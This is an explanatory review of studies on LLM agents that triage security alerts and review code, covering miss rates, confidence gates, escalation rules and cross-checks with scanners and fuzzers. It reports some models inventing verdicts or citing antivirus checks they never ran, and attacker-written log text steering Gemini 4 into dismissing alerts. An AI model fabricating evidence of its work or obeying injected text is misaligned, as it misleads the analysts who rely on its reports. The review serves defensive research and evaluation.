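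The verdict is right, but the standard leaves much to the model's judgment. An intruder using a stolen password on a colleague's computer could produce the same series of successful logins, and the Judge itself decides what counts as "complete enough". A fixed rule in the software could instead require particular records before any dismissal. The Judge must also reach a verdict in the last round, even if the evidence meets neither standard, because AIDA has no "undecided" outcome.

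### Where the improvement came from

On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed seven attacks, or 3.1%, and raised 12 false alarms. It did investigate more before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, averaging 4.79 tool calls compared with 2.27. It cost about 11 cents per alert, roughly the same as CoVe.

AIDA sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, up from between 8.5% and 14.0% in the five earlier arrangements. It escalated 95 more alerts than Direct-Prompt, and 84 of those were attacks. Since 18.0% of the sample were attacks, even a perfect system would have escalated nearly as many alerts as AIDA. In the invented SOC used earlier, where 0.5% of alerts are attacks, AIDA would send only about 1.7% of alerts to analysts at the same error rates.

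The researchers removed the roles in turn to find out which ones mattered, and ran each version on 300 alerts, 54 of which were attacks. The counts are again calculated from the reported rates.

| Version | Attacks missed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary, who decides | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
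| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The full system missed the same number of attacks as the Strategist alone. The Adversary and Judge reduced false alarms, but only removing the Judge had a statistically significant effect. In the full run, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly cancelling a false alarm. It never caught an attack that the Strategist had wrongly dismissed.

The separate review did better than the self-reviews, but this experiment gives no evidence that it finds missed threats. Extra rounds cannot explain the improvement, because the Judge never ordered one with GPT-4.1, so the gain must come from the Strategist and the way it receives evidence.

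The Strategist's instructions are a likely cause. They describe a missed attack as much worse than a false alarm, tell the model to try other search terms and time windows after an empty result, and warn that finding no related events does not make an alert harmless. Tsegai and colleagues report no test in which Direct-Prompt received the same instructions. Such a test would be inexpensive, and it would help anyone deciding whether to use the other roles, since the Strategist alone used less than a fifth of the full system's tokens.

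The seven remaining misses include four of the five attack alerts that did not come from web scanning. AIDA missed all three alerts about scans for network services and one of the two in which the attacker used sudo, a command that runs programs with administrator rights. The other 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning, in which an attacker requests many addresses to find pages or to find weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. AIDA missed three of these.

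Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate. But an intruder with administrator rights can do far more damage than one still probing a website, so the sudo miss may matter more than all the missed web scans. Three of the seven misses are the alerts mentioned earlier whose log lines have harmless duplicates. Four followed at least one empty search, so AIDA still made the old mistake, though less often.

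### Summaries compared with retrieved evidence

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026), a Norwegian study posted in April, compares models given only a summary of the logs with models that can query them. The researchers used two half-hour periods from a web server's recorded logs, one with scanning, password guessing and an attempted break-in, and one with no attack. They invented an alert containing only the words "Suspicious behaviour" and asked four small models to judge it 100 times for each period.

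In the simpler version, the models received the alert and an overview of the network alerts, with totals and the most common alert types and addresses. No model called the attack malicious in any run. In the full workflow, a model chose up to four queries from a predefined set, could write one of its own, and had to request a keyword search of text logs. Ordinary code ran the searches. The same model then summarised the results and, in a separate step, gave a verdict or asked for one more round.

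| Model | Attack called malicious, overview only | Attack called malicious, workflow | Harmless case called benign, workflow | Harmless case called uncertain, workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 89% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 85% | 14% |

The workflow recognised the attack in about 93% of runs on average, but it reduced missed threats by less than this suggests. According to the paper's text, the models called the attack benign without the workflow, but the results show that three of the four mostly answered "uncertain". If a SOC sends uncertain cases to a person, the overview-only version would have dismissed the attack in 34% of runs, nearly all of them Gemma's or Qwen's, compared with just under 2% with the workflow.

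Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* attributes the difference to the structure around the model. But the workflow also gave the models evidence that the overview lacked. In one run, the keyword search found 286 failed logins for a single user in text logs that were not in the overview. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the orderly procedure and how much from the additional records.

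GPT-5-mini was the best model at recognising the attack, but it was uncertain in all 100 runs on harmless cases, even though it asked for a second round in 98 of them. If uncertain alerts go to an analyst, all 9,950 harmless alerts in the invented SOC would reach a person, at a cost of $497,500, compared with $23,000 for the 460 false alarms of the original system. Dismissing uncertain cases instead would be risky, because the model was also uncertain about the attack whenever it saw only the overview. The team could use the verdicts to decide which alerts to read first, but it would still have to review them all.

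The 93% mainly shows how consistently the models recognised one attack, because each model judged the same half-hour of attack logs 100 times. It does not estimate the share of attacks that such a workflow would catch. The instructions also named repeated login failures as something to look for, and the logs contained hundreds of them.

### When the evidence comes with the alert

If failed searches cause many of the misses, models should do better when given the right evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested this easier task as part of a benchmark called SIABench. Each of its 135 triage cases contains an alert and a recording of the network traffic around it, cut to about 10,000 packets. The model can examine the recording with analysis tools but does not have to find it.

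Claude 4.5 Sonnet missed 1 of the 55 attacks and raised 7 false alarms on the 80 harmless cases. GPT-5 missed 3 attacks and raised no false alarms, DeepSeek-Reasoner missed 4 and raised 12, and GPT-4o-mini missed 8 and raised 34. Even GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, missed only 15% of the attacks, a far smaller share than GPT-4.1 missed in any of the five original ALERT-BENCH arrangements.

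This fits the idea that retrieval is the harder part, but the two tests also differ in other ways. SIABench's attacks include floods of traffic and password guessing, which may be easier to recognise. Attack and harmless traffic also came from largely separate recordings, so a model could judge the whole file without understanding the particular alert. Of the 55 attacks, 50 came from one dataset, and all four models missed one of the five from the other.

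Longer investigations were much harder. In 25 other cases, the models had to answer several questions about an incident, and the best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answered every question correctly in only eight. Jajodia and colleagues report that some weaker models assumed the attacker was the address that had sent the most packets, while stronger models looked for the pattern of a scan. Early mistakes also led to later failures. A model that failed to extract a malicious file from the traffic could not answer later questions about the file.

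### Verdicts that cite a check nobody ran

Some models in SIABench invented answers or simulated results without evidence. In triage, a model might report that a file is clean according to an antivirus service it never consulted, and readers of the final report would see a check that never happened.

Elastic, which sells a SIEM and AI agents that work with it, built a benchmark to test for this error. Its staff created a fictional intrusion on a live system and gave more than two dozen models the same 21 tasks. In one task, the model must look up a file on VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus programs. The file's fingerprint matches that of a harmless test file that antivirus programs flag by design, so the correct answer never changes. The software records every tool call with its parameters and result, and the judges see these records without knowing which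 model produced them.

An answer that lacks the necessary tool calls can score at most 6 out of 10, even if it is correct. The recorded calls matter because the test file is famous, and a model may have learned in training that antivirus programs flag it. Such a model would pass a test that checked only the answer, but fail on new malware. For dismissals, a limit of 6 is too high, because a SOC that requires evidence should keep an alert open if the dismissal is unsupported.

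Elastic reports that its tests regularly expose invented verdicts, but its description of the method gives no rate. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that agents need careful testing on its platform. The method is still useful to others, because comparing a report with the log of tool calls needs no security expertise. However, the comparison cannot establish whether the search was adequate. For example, it would not flag the searches that came back empty in ALERT-BENCH, because the agents did run them.

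A system's categories can hide the same problem. In *CORTEX*, an earlier system in which several agents investigate an alert, a single agent can escalate the alert. But an alert with insufficient evidence is labeled "undetermined", a category the system treats as non-actionable. *CORTEX* also lists recall on real threats among its measures but omits it from the results table, so the published figures do not show how many attacks were missed.

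### One scenario, one older model

The ALERT-BENCH results are harder to interpret because two detection rules about rejected web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules and dismissing the rest would have missed five attacks and raised no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA's seven misses and 12 false alarms. The agents did not know this shortcut, but results from such a uniform set of attacks provide little evidence of how they would handle a more varied mix.

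The researchers also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. Those instructions include advice about scanning and reconnaissance alerts, where the alert itself may be the only sign of an attack. Some of the improvement may therefore come from advice that happened to suit this scenario.

A second scenario partly addresses this concern. It covers five days and a wider range of activity, including password cracking, remote commands and data theft. With unchanged instructions, AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts in a total of 337 alerts and raised two false alarms. However, the paper does not break the 20 alerts down by type. The five original arrangements were also not tested on this scenario, so it is unknown whether AIDA would still outperform them.

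Counting alerts is also different from counting attacks. A scan that requests hundreds of addresses raises many alerts, and an analyst who receives one of them may discover the rest. An investigation could therefore miss 40% of a scan's alerts and still detect the scan, whereas missing a single sudo alert could hide the most serious step of an intrusion. Because one attack can raise many alerts, the 225 alerts amount to far fewer than 225 independent tests, so the paper's confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

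The labels add some uncertainty. Any alert that matched no annotated attack event counted as harmless, so a model that caught an attack the annotators had overlooked would be counted as raising a false alarm. Even an expert with the same access might fail on the three attack alerts that have harmless duplicates, but these are far too few to explain the original miss rates.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may search better or be more careful about empty results. The researchers also ran AIDA with five openly available models on the 300-alert sample. Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1, with four misses and one false alarm. Gemma4 31B missed nothing but raised 31 false alarms, while GPT-OSS 120B missed 21 attacks and Llama 3.1 8B missed 49. Larger models did not always do better, and a good procedure was not enough when the model could not follow it.

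No one appears to have repeated the five-way comparison with the leading models of late 2026. The closest work is two other benchmarks from the autumn of 2026, but these test whether agents can give an account of an attack, while ALERT-BENCH tests decisions on single alerts. In *LEGION* (2026), where agents look for sparse signs of an attack among misleading records, frontier agents reported 91% to 96% of the findings they should have made, but only 82% to 88% of the individual indicators, such as addresses and file names, that a SOC would use to search for the intruder elsewhere. These results are much better than GPT-4.1's in ALERT-BENCH, but they can't be compared directly because the tasks differ.

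*APTInvestBench* (2026) reports less favourable results. Its agents investigate long, stealthy intrusions and must cite the records that support each conclusion. On average, eleven models retrieved sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the attack actions that the logs could reveal but cited sufficient evidence for only 25.0%, so they left some of the evidence they had found out of their reports.

The same benchmark also varied which logs were available. When the agents could use only records from the computers themselves, average coverage fell by 1.6 percentage points. But they no longer supported 35.5% of the attack actions they had previously supported with citations, even though the remaining logs still contained enough evidence. Average coverage changed little because the agents supported other actions instead. A SOC that changes its log collection can therefore miss attacks its AI used to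 document, even when the AI's overall score stays almost the same.

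## Simulations of rules that limit what an AI may dismiss

The experiments on recorded logs were meant to make an AI investigate better before it dismissed an alert. Another approach is to assume that the AI will make mistakes and limit which alerts it may dismiss. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a single-author preprint by Jérémy Canale dated November 2026, tests several such limits in a simulated company. It reports 56 experiments on an architecture that Canale had proposed in an earlier essay.

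The simulated company has 200 employees with 343 managed devices, and runs 23 services on 166 machines. Its 35 log sources follow Google's public descriptions of its systems and produce about 415,000 events a day. Canale injected attacks of 26 types, from stolen accounts to bulk copying of databases, and labelled every event that belonged to an attack. He also injected harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as nightly backups and engineers using emergency access during an outage.

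### From log events to the analysts' queue

Detectors read the events and emit a signal when something may be wrong, such as an employee logging in from an unknown device. A fusion step adds up the signals about the same person, device or service and raises an alert when their combined risk is high enough. A language model reads each alert and either dismisses it or leaves it open, and analysts see only the open alerts. In one run, a day's 422,509 events produced 4,732 signals and 85 alerts.

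Fusion gives each signal a weight w = s / (1 + f/10), where s is the detector's score and f is the number of times a day its rule fires. A signal with a score of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.82 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.09 if the rule fires 90 times. Each new signal then changes the risk r to

1 − (1 − r)(1 − w).

Two signals with a weight of 0.5 each give a risk of 0.75, which is above the alert threshold of 0.7. The risk halves every six hours, so minor anomalies on different days don't accumulate.

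The model receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background information such as the employee's role and usual hours. It answers "malicious", "benign", or "needs review", states its confidence, and cites the events it relied on. With no further limits, a "benign" verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 dismisses the alert.

### Dismissed alerts and lost attacks

Because one attack can raise several alerts, Canale counts a detected attack as lost only when no alert about it remains open. In the run described earlier, where Gemini 4 could dismiss any alert, it dismissed 21 of 59 attack alerts (36%) and lost 12 of the 39 detected attacks (31%). In the complete pipeline described below, it dismissed 109 of 395 attack alerts (28%) but lost none of the 127 detected attacks. A SOC that tracked only wrong dismissals would see little difference between the two systems.

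False alarms fell from 32.7 a day to 3.3 with Gemini 4 and to 2.7 with the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. However, Flash-Lite also dismissed the alerts for 17 of the 39 detected attacks (44%). Of all 73 attacks in the run, 53% had an open alert before the model reviewed the alerts, compared with 37% after Gemini 4's review and 30% after Flash-Lite's. The 34 undetected attacks never raised an alert, so no rule about dismissals could have helped catch them.

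Every event the models cited was in the alert, so invented evidence did not cause the errors. On real attacks, 56% to 68% of the cited events belonged to the attack, so the models often cited relevant records but misread them. Repeating the run gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts, so asking again would not have helped.

When Canale removed identity and device records from the prompt (the employee's role, team, usual hours, on-call status and device inventory entry), the share of attacks Flash-Lite kept fell from 30% to 21%, with no change in false alarms. Without these records, the model has little basis for judging what is normal for a particular person.

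In the earlier stages, the same gap mainly adds false alarms. Without the device inventory, fusion cannot link a laptop and an account that belong to the same person, so it treats them as two suspects and may raise alerts about both. False alarms rose from 31 to 51 a day, while the share of attacks detected barely changed. A SOC with a broken inventory may notice the extra alerts without realising that its AI has also started to dismiss more attacks.

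Canale also let Gemini 4 look up records itself. The model then missed 9 attacks instead of 12, but left 9.3 false alarms a day instead of 3.3.

### A gate on confidence and risk

The gate is ordinary software that lets the model dismiss an alert only if the model's stated confidence is at least 0.9 and the alert's risk is below 0.9. With Flash-Lite, the gate kept open 14 of the 31 attack alerts that the model would have dismissed, and recovered 6 of the 17 lost attacks. It also let through 4.6 more false alarms a day.

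The run was scored over a day and a half, so the gate added about seven false alarms while recovering six attacks. Counting the 14 attack alerts as well, analysts had about 21 more alerts to review. At the $50 per review assumed earlier, the extra reviews cost about $175 per recovered attack.

Attacks are far more common in this simulation than in a real company. If they were 100 times rarer, the gate would recover one attack every 25 days, and the extra false alarms in that time would cost about $5,750. This is still much less than the $100,000 loss assumed earlier, so the gate would be worth its cost despite the 11 attacks it fails to recover.

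The gate is only as reliable as the two numbers it checks. Canale evaluated the models' stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Flash-Lite scored 0.25, the same as a model that always states 0.5, and Gemini 4 scored 0.18. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026), which describes a layer that can pass a classifier's alerts to an analyst, warns that confident errors are common in language models. Tsegai and colleagues instruct AIDA's Judge to reserve a confidence of 0.8 or more for verdicts that the evidence directly supports, but this instruction does not guarantee that the stated confidence is accurate.

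### A model that is always 90% sure

A company that can't send its logs to an outside provider might run a small model on its own hardware. Canale trained one for this purpose, based on the openly available Qwen3-4B, and every trained version output a confidence of 0.9 for every answer. This was high enough to pass the gate's confidence check, so the check never stopped a dismissal. Because the confidence never varied, no limit could separate good verdicts from bad ones. Raising the limit to 0.95 would have blocked every dismissal and made the model useless as a filter.

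The constant came from the training examples, which all gave a confidence of 0.9. Canale recommends calculating confidence outside the model's text, for example from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, and calibrating it on alerts kept out of training. He did not test this.

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) gives the idea some support. Its system either handles a case automatically or sends it to a person. When the automated cases had to be 95% accurate, the system could automate almost none using a language model's own probabilities, partly because the values were bunched together. It could automate 42% using a separately calibrated score.

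Canale further trained some versions of the small model with reinforcement learning, in which the model earns points for its answers. Apart from smaller rewards for citing the right events, the scoring was as follows.

| Model's answer | Alert is an attack | Alert is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (dismiss) | −1 | +1 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

If the probability of an attack is p, dismissing the alert scores (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p points on average, and sending it for review scores 0.5p. Dismissing therefore scores higher when p is below 0.4. Review scores highest only between 0.4 and 0.5, because above 0.5 answering "malicious" scores higher. Under the earlier costs, escalation was worthwhile above a probability of 0.05%, so this reward favors dismissing alerts at up to 800 times that risk.

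The effect was worst on attack types that the model had not seen in training. After one pass through the training examples, the model wrongly dismissed 36% of the 83 alerts about such attacks. In six reinforcement learning runs that started from this model, the rate rose to between 43% and 86%. A second pass through the examples, without reinforcement learning, lowered the rate from 36% to 13%.

The reward is a plausible cause, but Canale could not confirm it. He repeated two of the runs with five times the penalty for dismissing an attack, which should have moved the break-even point from 40% to about 15%. Wrong dismissals fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose from 68% to 70% in the other. One reason the test was inconclusive is that this training method scores each answer relative to other answers to the same alert, so the size of the penalty cancelled out when those answers included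 only dismissals and requests for review.

In another experiment, where training covered all attack types, the original reward reduced wrong dismissals from 27% to 16%. The reward may therefore pull models towards a particular dismissal rate, whether they start above or below it.

### Alerts the model never decides

Some alerts can go to people regardless of the model's assessment. Canale's direct route sends a signal to analysts if its score is at least 0.9 and its rule fires fewer than five times a day. One example is a program trying to break out of its isolated environment. The frequency limit restricts how many alerts reach analysts this way, since a rule that starts firing constantly loses its direct route.

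When Canale added this route to the otherwise unrestricted Gemini 4, the number of lost attacks fell from 12 to nine, and false alarms did not increase. In the complete pipeline with Gemini 4, the route prevented no further losses and added about 0.2 false alarms a day. With the small model after one training pass, it prevented the loss of four attacks. The route is therefore most useful as a safeguard when the model is weak.

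A separate policy sends every alert with a risk of at least 0.9 to analysts without calling the model. This changes no decisions when the gate is also in place, because the gate already prevents the model from dismissing these alerts. But it reduced model calls from 596 to 482, and analysts received the riskiest alerts without the wait of about seven seconds for Gemini 4.

With both rules in place, 102 of the 127 attacks detected across three simulated worlds reached analysts regardless of the model's verdicts. Each world is a separately generated two-day period with its own employees, schedules and attacks. The model could wrongly dismiss at most the other 25 attacks, but these produced weaker signals and were less obvious.

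### Several alerts for one attack

Correlating signals across linked identities makes it harder for a single wrong dismissal to hide an attack. The pipeline records which people, devices, sessions and services appear together in events. When a signal concerns one of them, 40% of the signal's weight also counts towards those linked to it. The pipeline excludes links through anything with more than 150 neighbours, such as a service that everyone uses, because these would spread suspicion across the whole company.

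Correlation helped mainly with attacks that crossed several parts of the infrastructure. With at most ten false alarms a day, it raised the share of these attacks detected from 62% to 81%. For attacks confined to one part, the share rose only from 63% to 66%.

Correlating alerts also seems to have reduced wrong dismissals of attacks. With correlated alerts and no gate, Gemini 4 wrongly dismissed 4 of 127 detected attacks, or 3%, compared with 31% when each person or device was scored alone. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the correlated version also used better-tuned rules and its figure comes from three worlds instead of one. Still, no other change had such a large effect. Adding the gate then kept the last four attacks from being dismissed, but produced 2.5 more false alarms a day.

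Several alerts about one attack are not independent checks, because the same model judges them all. But each alert can include different events, so the model may misread one set of records and still read the next correctly.

This redundancy also matters because text written by an attacker can sway a model's verdict, even when the model is told to treat everything in the logs as untrusted. In a small test against the complete pipeline, such text led Gemini 4 to dismiss two alerts. None of the seven targeted attacks was missed, because each had another open alert. In the two cases where an alert was dismissed, the attacker could not influence the other one.

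Because of this redundancy, analysts see the same attack several times. The pipeline opened 4.3 case files per detected attack, compared with 2.2 without correlation. The links depend on complete identity records, so the missing inventory described earlier would weaken this protection too.

### The complete pipeline on familiar and new attacks

Canale then combined all these rules and tried different models at the end of the pipeline. The three worlds contained 209 attacks in total.

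| Model at the end | Attacks kept (of 209) | False alarms a day | Lost by the model (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 127 | 17.8 | – |
| Gemini 4 | 127 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 126 | 11.1 | 1 |
| Small model, one training pass | 112 | 2.2 | 15 |
| Small model, one pass and reinforcement learning | 123 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Small model, two training passes | 127 | 10.2 | 0 |

With Gemini 4, the pipeline that used the policy kept 61% of the attacks. Pipelines without the policy raised fewer false alarms but also kept fewer attacks. Gemini 4 with only the direct route kept 43%, with 3.1 false alarms a day, and Flash-Lite with no limits kept 33%, with 2.9 a day.

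The small model with one training pass had the fewest false alarms of any model in the table but missed the most attacks. A team that judged these models by the alerts in its queue would probably choose that one.

Losing none of 25 attacks is encouraging, but the sample is small. A model that lost 11% of such attacks would have about a 5% chance of losing none. Canale generated three more worlds after fixing the design, and Gemini 4 lost four attacks in them. The pipeline kept 57% of the attacks in these worlds, again with 5.8 false alarms a day.

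Most of the missed attacks never raised an alert for the model to see, so limits on what it may dismiss could not have helped. Canale had adjusted the detection rules using 16 of the 26 attack types and wrote the other ten later to test the rules on new attacks. In the first three worlds, the pipeline detected 113 of 128 attacks of the familiar types (88%) but only 14 of 81 attacks of the new types (17%). Gemini 4 changed neither figure.

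Some of the gap came from a missing detector. The pipeline did not notice when someone read an entire database table or copied far more data than usual between sites, if only one log recorded the activity. Canale added a check that compares the volume of data with what is normal for that hour of the day. In a separate set of ten worlds, the pipeline then found 29 of 39 such attacks without extra false alarms. However, he wrote the check after seeing which attacks the pipeline had missed, so this result does not show how the pipeline would handle a new type of attack.

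### New attacks and a fixed review budget

A model can also be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar attack that does reach it. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) tested fast models that read every request to a website and either close it or escalate it for slower examination. They placed known attacks in recorded browsing traffic and excluded one of seven attack families at a time when training the models and setting thresholds. Each model could escalate at most 5% of harmless requests.

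One unseen family was path traversal, in which an attacker tries to reach files outside a website's public folders. Over ten training runs, the ModernBERT detector gave between 37% and 60% of these attacks a probability of being malicious below 5%. A gate that allows dismissal at 95% confidence would have closed all of those low-scoring attacks. Within the 5% budget, the detector escalated only 50% to 81% of the path traversal attacks, compared with nearly all of them when its training included the family. Because the results varied so much between runs, a single run could be misleading.

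Two commercial models, Jev and Clef, escalated at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family within the same budget. The researchers had not trained either model on any of these families, but the attacks are public and the developers do not disclose their training data, so the models may have seen the attacks before. In a separate test on exploits that appeared after each model's release, Jev escalated all nine and Clef escalated four of five.

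Some of Jev's success on recent exploits may be due to the unusual form of the requests. When Kisielewicz and colleagues replaced the attack in an exploit with ordinary values, Jev still escalated 37% of the resulting harmless requests.

A 5% budget is also large for a busy website, because a site with a million harmless requests a day would have to examine up to 50,000 of them. At a budget of 0.1%, or 1,000 requests, Jev escalated between 82% and 97% of each unseen family, and Clef escalated between 68% and 91%.

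### Rules that promise a maximum miss rate

A SOC can let an AI dismiss new alerts only if it missed no real threats among past ones, rather than choosing a confidence limit in advance. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) applied this rule to four kinds of alert from a large company's SOC. An AI agent follows written triage instructions, and a language model revises them based on the agent's mistakes. The system uses a version of the instructions only if the agent escalates every real threat among 100 past alerts when following it. If no version passes, all alerts of that kind go to people.

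On 150 later alerts of each kind, the agent again caught every threat for three of the four kinds. For the fourth it caught only 80.7%, though agents whose instructions were improved by two other methods caught 49% to 58%. The rule's weakness is that the past alerts contain few threats, only eight or nine for two of the kinds. An agent that missed 30% of threats would still have about a 6% chance of catching all eight.

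The labels in this study are the analysts' own decisions. If the analysts wrongly dismissed a threat and the agent did the same, the study counts the agent as correct. Perfect recall therefore means the agent escalated everything the analysts escalated, which is a weaker result than missing no threats.

Conformal prediction uses labelled past cases to choose a set of plausible answers for a new case, and mathematically guarantees that the set includes the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the set contains more than one answer, the system can escalate the case. The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the past ones, and attackers have an incentive to make theirs different. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) found that an attacker who could repeatedly query the model reduced how often the set included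 the true answer by up to 19 percentage points.

The standard guarantee also applies to the average over all cases. A system that dismisses every alert in the invented SOC is right 99.5% of the time, so it would meet a 99% guarantee while missing every attack. A SOC that wants to limit missed threats needs a separate guarantee for attacks, and enough labelled attacks to calculate it.

Guaranteeing a low error rate requires more escalation when an AI makes several decisions in a row. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, considers an agent that classifies an attack, identifies the technique and chooses a response. To keep the total error rate below 10%, the usual method limits each step to an error rate of 3.3%, so the agent escalates far more cases than necessary. Because the steps often fail on the same cases, Li proposes measuring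 how often they fail together and setting the limits accordingly.

All these rules assume that the people who receive escalated alerts will recognise the attacks. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models reviewers who recognise 90% of them. As the share of alerts they review rises from 12% to 100%, the probability of a false alarm falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the probability of detecting an attack also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%. Detection falls because the modelled system acts on unreviewed alerts, so a reviewer can only cancel a detection. In a SOC that ignores unreviewed alerts, more review would catch more attacks.

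Canale's figures for attacks kept don't account for reviewers' errors either, because an attack counts as kept once it has an open alert. If analysts recognised 90% of those attacks, the complete pipeline's figure would fall from 61% to about 55%.

### Ideal logging and real logs

The simulation gives the pipeline better records than most companies have. In the main tests, every part of the infrastructure produces logs, and complete tables show which person owns each device and which service each job belongs to. For this reason, Canale calls the positive results best cases. Without logs from running programs and network connections, a simpler version of the pipeline detected 28% of attacks instead of 72%.

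The simulated company also suffers about 49 attacks a day. With the complete pipeline, analysts opened about 91 case files a day, and fewer than five of them contained no attack. In a real company most files would contain none, and analysts who rarely see an attack may read alerts less carefully. When Canale multiplied the people and traffic by ten, a related pipeline limited to ten false alarms a day found 32% of attacks, down from 62%.

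On real logs, the detection stages found almost nothing that a SOC could use. One dataset contains 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team had staged attacks. It has a single log source and no tables linking people to devices, and the attackers' logins look like the many legitimate logins by people using a machine for the first time. Detectors that flag unusual behaviour found 37% of the 169 attack cases, but raised 32,000 false alarms a day. With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, only one version found anything, and it raised a single useful alert, with evidence on 19 of the cases.

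Another dataset records the activity of programs on one computer during three labelled attacks. Correlation across linked entities detected all three, but with 109 false alarms a day. No version detected any of the attacks when limited to ten false alarms a day. Canale did not run the language model or its gate on either dataset, so his rules for limiting dismissals have been tested only on simulated attacks.

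## Tests against scanners, fuzzers and other security tools

Source code is easier to recheck than a passing event because it stays the same and a second tool can read all of it. To cross-check an AI code review, a team runs the AI and a conventional security tool on the same version of the code. If the versions differ by even one fix, a flaw that only one of them reports may be missing from the code the other checked.

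The two reports will describe the same flaw in different words, so the team reduces each finding to a location and a weakness type. The location is a file and line number, with a few lines of tolerance. The type usually comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of programming flaws. The team can then sort the findings by whether the AI, the tool or both reported them. A finding that only the tool reported may be a flaw the AI missed or a false alarm, so the team tries to confirm it by running the code with an input that should trigger the flaw.

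The comparison can include flaws that neither side reported only if the team knows about them from another source. In *LLMSec-AV*, Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman (2026) used later repairs. They took an old version of Autoware, open-source software for self-driving vehicles, and searched 7,561 later changes for security fixes. From these fixes they identified 46 places where the old code was probably weak. Two small, openly available language models then read 161 functions that included these places. The table shows the overlap when both models had a list of 18 weakness types to look for, with counts calculated from the published recall figures.

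| | gpt-oss 20B found it | gpt-oss 20B missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral 22B found it | 16 | 19 | 35 |
| Codestral 22B missed it | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 20 | 26 | 46 |

Codestral found far more, but the weaker model still caught four of the 11 flaws that Codestral missed.

These counts depend on how a match is defined. Haque and colleagues accepted any finding within ten lines of a known flaw, even if it described a different problem. To estimate how many matches were luck, they moved each model's findings to random lines within the functions it had reported on and recounted the matches, repeating this 2,000 times. Codestral matched 76% of the flaws but would have matched 38% by chance. Requiring the weakness type to agree would be stricter, but it works only if the AI names a type. The models' findings almost never fitted one of the 18 types without the list, whereas 82%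 of Codestral's findings and 96% of gpt-oss's did with it.

### What static analysis can see

Static analysis applies rules to code without running it. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes how tools such as CodeQL turn a program into a database and search it for paths from a source (such as text typed by a user) to a sink (such as an instruction that runs a system command).

Scanners track data only roughly, because precise tracking would take too long on millions of lines of code. In one of Xiong and Zhang's examples, a program stores a user's text under one label and a harmless word under another, then runs a command containing the harmless word. The scanners CodeQL and Semgrep both warn of an attack because they don't track which label the program read.

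Imprecise data tracking can also miss a dangerous path. Haque and colleagues wrote CodeQL rules to follow data from the messages that Autoware's components send each other. Autoware has more than 1,200 functions that receive messages, but the rules found nothing until the researchers added a description of how a message is unpacked.

Some flaws come from missing code, so a rule has no suspicious line to match. For example, a vehicle may keep steering by the last position it received after the sensor stops sending data, because nobody wrote a check on the data's age. Whether such a check is needed depends on what the data controls. For reasons like these, Haque and colleagues judged that six of their 18 weakness types could not be expressed directly as rules.

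A lack of warnings is also no evidence that code is safe if the scanner never loaded it. The existing CodeQL database for Autoware covered only nine of the 161 functions, so Haque and colleagues had to rebuild it before comparing anything. Comments that silence warnings cause a similar problem. Xiong and Zhang cite research in which 50.8% of these comments no longer silenced anything but could still hide a real flaw introduced later. The team should therefore set the scanner to ignore these comments when cross-checking.

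### When a fuzzer stays silent

Fuzzing runs code on many generated inputs and watches for crashes. The tester usually adds sanitizers, which are checks that stop the program when it makes an error such as reading memory it has already released. A crash at the suspected line is much stronger evidence than an opinion about the code, and anyone can reproduce it.

A fuzzing run without crashes is no evidence that code the fuzzer never reached is safe. If part of a program runs only when four bytes of input have one exact value, about one random input in 4.3 billion will reach it. Fuzzers that track which code they have reached and build on inputs that reach new code do better, but they still miss some code. A fuzzing result therefore needs to include a record of which lines ran.

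To fuzz a single function, someone must write a harness, a small program that passes inputs to it. Haque and colleagues had a language model write harnesses for 187 AI findings, and none of the findings was confirmed. But 173 of the harnesses did not compile, mostly because the model lacked information about Autoware's data types and functions. Of the other 14, one compiled too late to run, and 13 ran for 15 minutes each without a fault. Because 174 of the harnesses never ran, a report of "187 findings tested, no crashes" would have greatly overstated the evidence that the findings were false alarms.

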